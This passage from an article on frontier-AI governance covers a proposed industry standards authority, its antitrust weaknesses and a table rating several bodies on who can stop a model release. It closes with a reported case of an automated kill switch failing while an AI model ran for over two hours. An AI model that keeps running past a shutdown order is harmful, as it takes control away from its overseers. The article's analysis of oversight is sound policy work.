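The Trump administration considered a version of Hassabis's plan in July. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a proposal for a body that would report to the SEC. The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed new regulation. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting.

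Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to go ahead without government oversight. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on a standards body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body's name is provisional and that its launch is planned by the end of 2026 or early 2027. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors, which would fill some of the gaps in the White House Accord. The companies hadn't settled whether it would test models itself, and its enforcement powers were unclear.

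The companies left out the government, and with it much of what makes FINRA effective. Their authority could expel a member, but a company can sell AI models without belonging to it. The authority would also have a weaker defence against antitrust claims, because no agency would supervise it. In 1975 the Supreme Court protected the New York Stock Exchange from an antitrust suit over fixed commissions because the SEC had the power to supervise those commissions.

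Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments. The possible scientific advisers included Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI committee that can halt releases. He has the expertise, but he would be helping to set rules for OpenAI's competitors as well as for the company he oversees. The organisers hadn't yet approached some of the possible advisers.

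There was no public sign by early December that the authority had opened. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August and became DeepMind's chair, but he still calls for international standards. On 4 December he backed a set of AI principles launched by King Charles at Buckingham Palace, and said such questions "cannot be left to technologists alone". The principles aren't designed to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

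### Four things to ask of each design

Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a simple way to compare these designs. They want every company to explain publicly who can stop a model, and they accept an answer only if it contains four things:

- a named person who owns the decision, since a committee or job title isn't enough
- the date when the arrangement took effect or will do so
- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
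- a stop that somebody has used, or tested while independent observers watched, or an honest admission that neither has happened

The table applies these questions to the proposals, and to three bodies that already have some power over a company.

| Design | Who could stop a release | Date | Number | Stop used or tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No named person, though a board could act | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None required | None required |
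| Hassabis's body | The body, but only once its tests became compulsory | Hoped for by the end of 2026 | Up to 30 days for testing | No |
| The three companies' authority | Undecided | End of 2026 or early 2027 | None announced | No |
| Amodei's agency | A federal agency | Needs a law first | None announced | No |
| Appia | Nobody | Already founded | None announced | It has no stop |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | The committee, under Zico Kolter | Since September 2024 | Two formal requests for delay | Used, according to Kolter |
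| Anthropic's trust | Directors, whom the trustees can mostly replace | Since 2023 | None published | Not publicly known |
| Commerce Department | The department, through export controls | June 2026 | About two and a half weeks | Used |

None of them passes completely. The SSC comes closest among the private bodies, although the decision belongs to a committee and no independent observer has confirmed its account. The Commerce Department's stop is the best documented, but it had no published rules, so it is a poor model for routine decisions. The Accord does well on dates but badly on everything else.

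The test has limits, since a company could name a junior manager to take the blame or arrange an easy drill. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that counting stops can mislead, because a careful company may fix problems before a stop is needed. They also looked at fifty older safeguards, from football referees to bank supervision, and found that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. That is encouraging, but such a list is much less likely to include safeguards that started small and then disappeared.

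They suggest that companies begin by publishing who holds each power, which a single company could do next week without anyone's permission. A contract could then give an outsider the right to stop a training run or release, and a law could make the arrangement last. Anthropic has already promised independent evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. A clause letting them halt a release would make them supervisors, as long as Anthropic couldn't dismiss them for using it.

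Whoever orders an AI system shut down also needs a reliable way to do it. According to Fladgate, an automated kill switch failed on 20 September 2026, and an AI model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.
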